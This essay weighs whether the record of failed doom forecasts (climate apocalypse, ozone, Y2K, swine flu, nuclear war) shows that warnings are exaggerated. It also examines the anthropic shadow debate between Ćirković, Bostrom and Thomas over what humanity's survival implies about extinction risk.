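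Ridley is right that the forecasts for Germany's forests were far too gloomy. The German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich said "they cannot be saved", but they went on growing. Ridley is less convincing when he blames the acidity of lakes mainly on new forests. Lakes in southern Norway and the Adirondack Mountains of New York became too acid for many fish, and many of those lakes have been recovering since sulphur emissions fell.

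Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study's criteria could turn even nonexistent risks into "real" ones. By his account, Hansen and colleagues treated regulators' cautious upper limits as measured values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He says they also counted an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might get different numbers. For example, the review of Mazur's book calls the cranberry scare false, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved.

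Cox's objection is strong, especially for the open cases. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of all the cases. Even then, the critics would have been wrong or premature about most of their examples. But the study can't support the chapter's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. It included only false positives that a critic had written about, and made no comparable count of ignored dangers. The European Environment Agency's earlier volume had collected such dangers, but its editors chose them because the warnings had been right, much as Ridley chose warnings that had been wrong.

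One of the four confirmed cases shows the danger of using base rates carelessly. When swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in 1976, officials knew that no new strain of influenza had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics had also come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an 11-year cycle with the next epidemic due in 1977. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the government went ahead with mass vaccination. The epidemic didn't come, even though the past record was accurate.

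### Forecasts of climate apocalypse

The count closest to Ridley's subject found the worst record. Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now* (2021) reviewed public forecasts of climate catastrophe. Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), puts the total at 79 since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. On average, the 11 forecasts made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. These averages give some support to Landau-Taylor's complaint that doom always seems to be a decade or two off.

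About 43 per cent of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty, and these tended to be more visible online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs. The forecasts the public hears most about are therefore a poor guide to what climate scientists expect, and their failures are weak evidence that the scientists are wrong.

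Rode and Fischbeck point out that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". This is strictly true of extinction forecasts, because nobody would be left to record that they came true. It is less true of forecasts of famine or ecosystem collapse, which survivors could record, so the score of zero is somewhat informative. Some of the failures are also hard to score. Prince Charles, as he then was, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted by a certain date. If no collapse has happened by that date, he may have been wrong, or the collapse may have become unavoidable but not happened yet. But he later set new deadlines, which suggests that he didn't believe the old ones had been right.

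### Turning a count into a probability

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for estimating the chance of a hit from a past record, for someone who knows nothing else about the case:

(hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

The additions work like one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so a short record can't produce a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. The rule gives 19/33, or 58 per cent, for Mazur's warnings; 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, for a list of 20 failures and no successes; and 1/50, or 2 per cent, for the 48 expired climate forecasts.

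The rule assumes that the cases are comparable and that nobody picked them by outcome. The rule is therefore meaningless for a list of 20 hand-picked failures, although such a list leaves the impression that a warning has roughly a 4.5 per cent chance of coming true. The other two numbers are better founded, but they answer different questions. Mazur asked whether the hazard existed. Rode and Fischbeck asked whether a catastrophe as large as the forecast arrived on time. Hansen and colleagues asked whether regulation had been unnecessary, which depends on the cost of acting as well as on the danger.

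A warning can be right on one of these questions and wrong on another. Mad cow disease was a real hazard, but it killed far fewer people than the highest estimate. The British government's bans on contaminated feed and offal were still sensible, and may be one reason deaths stayed low. So Ridley can be right that forecasters usually exaggerate the size of a danger, even if the danger is usually real, as Mazur argues.

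None of the three studies measured how many doom forecasts in a fair sample got the size of the disaster right, which is the number the base-rate argument needs. The climate count comes closest, but it covers only one hazard, and its forecasts aren't independent. If the climate is less sensitive to greenhouse gases or people are more adaptable than activists think, dozens of forecasts will fail for the same reason, so the 48 failures are weaker evidence than failed forecasts about 48 separate hazards would be.

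### Disasters that people prevented

Critics of Ridley's essay pointed out that a count of failed warnings is also misleading if it includes warnings of disasters that people prevented. Sceptics reasonably reply that "we prevented it" can excuse any failed forecast, even if the disaster was never going to happen.

We can test the claim that people averted a disaster by acting on a warning. We can check whether the forecaster said beforehand what would avert the harm, whether people did it in time and on a large enough scale, and whether the cause of the harm then weakened. We can also check whether the harm appeared where people did little, or whether there is some other good reason to think it would have.

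Vaccination can't have prevented the swine flu epidemic forecast in 1976. The campaign left some 160 million Americans unprotected, and the virus didn't spread among them.

Chemists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Ridley wrote in 2012 that "the predicted recovery of the ozone layer never happened". He argued that the Antarctic hole had stopped growing before the restrictions took effect and then failed to shrink, so nobody could claim that politics had averted a catastrophe.

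Ridley was judging too early. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so nobody should have expected much recovery by 2012. The hole had stopped getting deeper partly because the chlorine was already destroying nearly all the ozone in one layer of the Antarctic stratosphere. Later evidence contradicts his view. In the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, its head of atmospheric research, Paolo Laj, said monitoring confirms that the ozone layer is "well on track to recovery". The organization's 2022 assessment with the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

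The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to its long-term trend. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) measured its largest ozone deficit at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UNEP office that serves the treaty, attributed this to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and noted that ozone concentrations stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. Ridley's claim that the hole grows "to roughly the same extent each year" was a fair description of its area, but the chlorine that causes the hole is declining.

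We can't observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, so the last part of the test relies on models. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The growth rate is a guess, but the chemistry is well understood. Emissions that the treaty does not restrict still matter. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, studied ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. About 3.6 per cent of production leaks out, rather than the 0.5 per cent negotiators had assumed, and the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

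The hazard was real, but Ridley is right that some of the stories people told about it at the time were false alarms. Al Gore wrote of hunters finding blind rabbits, and newspapers reported sheep in Patagonia with cataracts. The sheep had an eye infection, and there were no further reports of the rabbits.

The Y2K bug is harder to judge. Ridley includes it in his list of exaggerated fears without discussing it. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent the late 1990s finding and fixing the fault, at an estimated cost of hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide.

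The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, an unrepaired hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. But Italy and Russia started repairs late, spent far less than the United States, and had hardly more trouble. This was partly because they used software that American companies had already repaired, and because Russia depended less on computers. Their experience still counts against the forecasts of failing power grids and empty shops, because a danger that severe should have done visible damage in the countries that prepared least. The repairs probably prevented many expensive faults, but not a catastrophe.

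## Does the fact that we survived make the record misleading?

A count of past warnings can mislead even if nobody picked the cases by outcome or mistook a prevented disaster for a false alarm. If an extinction forecast had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every extinction forecast that people can look back on has failed, however dangerous the world has been.

The political scientist Ryan Briggs argued that people have predicted the end of the world many times, often at the hands of gods, and as far as we know have always been wrong. A blogger replied that this should not comfort us, because only people whose world did not end can count the failed predictions. They would find that every prediction had failed whether humanity had been safe all along or very lucky.

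The blogger took this idea from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that no one could observe because it would have left no observers. Ćirković and his co-authors argued that it makes the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars look smaller than they are.

### The formula

Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption had probability P of happening during some past period, and that humans had probability Q of surviving it if it did. If it did not happen, they survived for certain. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the eruption happened, given that people are here to ask:

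PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the probability that the eruption happened and people survived it. The denominator adds the probability that there was no eruption, the only other way for people to be here.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, for which the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have the eruption, and the inhabitants would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and geologists would find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them, or one in eleven, even though eruptions struck half of the original 1,000.

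Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times the 9 per cent that survivors would estimate. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events certain to kill everyone, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They apply this only to hazards that could have destroyed us or our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. We can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole by studying the stars around us, so the shadow hardly affects that estimate. But they do apply it to the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had argued that the machine was safe partly because cosmic rays with even more energy have struck the Earth for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to make this argument if the Earth had been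 destroyed.

### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the formula but not the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, because life is less likely to last where they are common. Given that life has lasted, the record probably shows fewer of these events than the true rate would suggest, as Ćirković and colleagues say. Thomas claims that these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

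He illustrates this with a man called Jack, the latest in a long line of Earthlings, only one of whom lives in each generation. Before each generation there is some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and Jack knows how likely life is to survive one. He wants to estimate the chance of an eruption from the traces that past eruptions left in the rocks.

A small example shows how the effects cancel. Suppose there have been 11 generations and one eruption, and each eruption has a 10 per cent chance of sparing life. Jack compares two possible eruption rates per generation: 1 in 11, which matches the rock record, and 1 in 2.

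| Outcome | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 generations | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Together, the rocks and Jack's survival favour the lower rate by 72 to 1, just as a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin. The danger to Jack's ancestors makes no difference to what he should believe about the rate, because once he knows that there was one eruption, the chance that it spared life is 10 per cent whichever rate is correct. If he took his survival for granted, the rocks would favour the higher rate, but survival is so unlikely at that rate that the evidence as a whole favours the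 lower one.

A survivor who already knows the true rate of eruptions can use the factor of 5.5 to work out how few to expect in the rocks. Jack has a different question, because he has seen the rocks and wants to know the rate.

To answer the objection that Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and who learns everything about the Earth's history. Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why either of them should learn anything about volcanoes from that.

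Thomas accepts that survivorship bias exists. If a researcher seeks out ten hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if he had randomly picked ten young people who ate the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

### What each side has to assume

Suppose humanity has survived ten threats, each of which could have killed everyone. If each had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the probability of surviving all ten was about 0.001. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was about 0.6. Thomas would count that ratio of roughly 600 as evidence for the lower risk. On that view, someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should become more than 99 per cent sure of the lower one, and should give an eleventh threat of the same kind about a 5 per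 cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who treats survival as given learns nothing from it, so they still think the two risks equally likely and give the eleventh threat a 27.5 per cent chance.

A believer in the shadow needs a reason for treating survival as given. One possible reason is that nobody can observe their own absence, so our existence should never surprise us. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay by Toby Crisford, tests this idea with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live, then have to play again with either gun. If your survival is no evidence about which gun you picked, you have no reason to prefer it to the other one. But switching is hard to defend, because players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, whereas players who switch are sure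 to use the dangerous gun once and survive about one time in 1,000.

The other possible reason is that there may be a vast number of inhabited planets. Some would then reach our stage of history no matter how common catastrophes were, and their inhabitants would all find that they had survived. Similarly, a respectable explanation of why the Earth suits life so well is that there are many planets and observers appear only on the suitable ones.

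But it works only if we compare ourselves just with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. If we compare ourselves with everyone who ever lives on such planets, our survival is evidence of safety again. (The wider comparison also brings in the doomsday argument, a separate and much disputed argument that humanity's future is probably short.) Crisford finds the narrow comparison arbitrary, and he notes that Bostrom argued in an earlier book that we should trust this sort of reasoning only when it doesn't depend heavily on which observers we choose. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), a paper about how common life is in the universe, proposes a method whose main conclusions don't depend on that choice as long as the group is large enough, but the shadow argument requires a small group.

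Thomas also has to make two assumptions. The first is that Jack and Jill, given everything else they know, should think they are equally likely to turn out to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate. The second is that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally be that confident it will happen, regardless of how it would change the number of people who ever live. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. But we rely on it whenever we toss a coin, so giving it up would force us to revise much more of our reasoning than giving up the anthropic shadow would.

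The replies to Crisford and Thomas have not held up. Jonas Moss answered Crisford that we see only histories with survivors, so the calculation should take survival as given from the start, but he later withdrew the argument. A reader of Thomas's paper imagined a game in which players draw balls from jars and die if they draw a red one. After many rounds, the survivors choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. They have seen only green balls, so the reader expected that they would be wrong to trust their record and draw again. He then simulated the game and found that trusting the record was the best strategy, because players with safer jars are much more likely to survive that long.

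Another reader found a small leftover effect when there are several planets and people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who ever live. In his example, it raised the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis from about 36 to 39 per cent. Even this effect seems to come from the doomsday argument rather than the anthropic shadow.

Thomas has the stronger argument in this dispute, and the outcome greatly affects some estimates. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 1 in 14,000. They worried that this evidence might be weaker than it seems, because a species may need a long time to become able to study its own past. In the extreme case where humans needed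 the whole 200,000 years, their correction would make our survival worthless as evidence. Thomas answers that reaching that point is also evidence of low risk, so the original calculation stands.

For other hazards the choice of method matters less. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to estimate the risk of cosmic catastrophes in a way the shadow could not distort. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would rarely have time to produce observers before a catastrophe. Since the Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's simpler method gives 4.5 billion years. Either figure makes the risk tiny on a human timescale.

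Some writers who accept the shadow draw more alarming conclusions from it. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) thinks the shadow usually shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could trigger it. If Thomas is right, a long quiet period is a reason to think that no such catastrophe is overdue.

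### Which forecasts the shadow could affect

The anthropic shadow has almost no effect on the cases Ridley lists. Mad cow disease, an end to the world's oil and Ehrlich's famines would all have left billions of people alive to record them, and when Q is 1 the formula gives back P. Counting surviving people instead of surviving worlds changes little. A famine that killed 500 million people in 1968 would have left about 86 per cent of humanity alive. If such a famine had a 50 per cent chance of happening, a randomly chosen survivor would have about a 46 per cent chance of finding it in the past. Ehrlich's famines did not occur, and observer selection cannot explain their absence from the record.

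Most people would have survived the famines and shortages that these forecasts predicted, which also makes the forecasts poor precedents for extinction. They show how often people have exaggerated disasters that leave survivors. Past extinction forecasts are closer precedents for a new one, but we can only ever see them fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true.

For many hazards that could kill everyone, we can partly get around this problem by counting smaller versions, which leave survivors. If asteroids large enough to end human life struck often, smaller ones should strike even more often and leave craters. Ćirković and colleagues accept this method in principle, but say it is unclear at what size the extrapolation should start.

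### Russell's odds

Bertrand Russell's forecast of nuclear extinction, which Bailey counts among the failed prophecies, is a better test than the forecasts about famine or oil. In October 1961 Russell, a philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, warned a crowd in Trafalgar Square that it would take luck for anyone there to survive another year. In Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), the interviewer pointed out that the year had passed and asked whether Russell would revise his estimate. Russell replied that "we have been extremely lucky so far" and that he saw no reason for optimism. He put the odds at three to one against the human race surviving the century.

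This was close to the anthropic shadow argument, 47 years before it was named, because Russell treated survival as luck and not as evidence about the danger. He had some excuse, since the year in question had ended with the Cuban missile crisis. His new odds also worked out to a risk of just under 4 per cent a year if spread evenly over the rest of the century, so one more safe year would have been weak evidence against them.

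Surviving until 2000 was a harder test. Russell's odds gave it a probability of 25 per cent, while an optimist who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent would have given it 99 per cent. On Thomas's view, survival therefore favours the optimist by about four to one. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should now give Russell's odds a 20 per cent chance of being right, which is far from a refutation. Someone who treats survival as given would not change their mind. Russell's forecast is therefore weak evidence that extinction warnings are exaggerated and no evidence that they are sound.

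Some of what Russell feared would also have left survivors. When Playboy asked how destructive a nuclear war would be, he said it would kill, at a minimum, half the people in America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain. Well over 2 billion people elsewhere would have survived to record it. Even someone who fully accepts the shadow can therefore count the absence of such a war as evidence that Russell overestimated the danger.

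### New kinds of threat

All these calculations assume that the next threat resembles the earlier ones. Jack's rocks are evidence about volcanoes, and the 5 per cent estimate for an eleventh threat applies only if that threat is as dangerous as the other ten. Thomas accepts that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe arising from social or technological developments. Ćirković and colleagues likewise say that we can seldom learn much from the distant past about dangers that humans create. In 1944 humanity had already survived for 200,000 years, but nobody could have inferred from that how dangerous nuclear weapons would be.

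Past survival could be better evidence about a new threat if the same thing protected us each time, such as people's ability to notice a danger and correct it. Bailey's argument about trial and error relies on that ability. But for almost all of those 200,000 years, people survived asteroids and supervolcanoes without understanding them or doing anything to stop them, so their survival is very weak evidence of how well we manage dangers of our own making.
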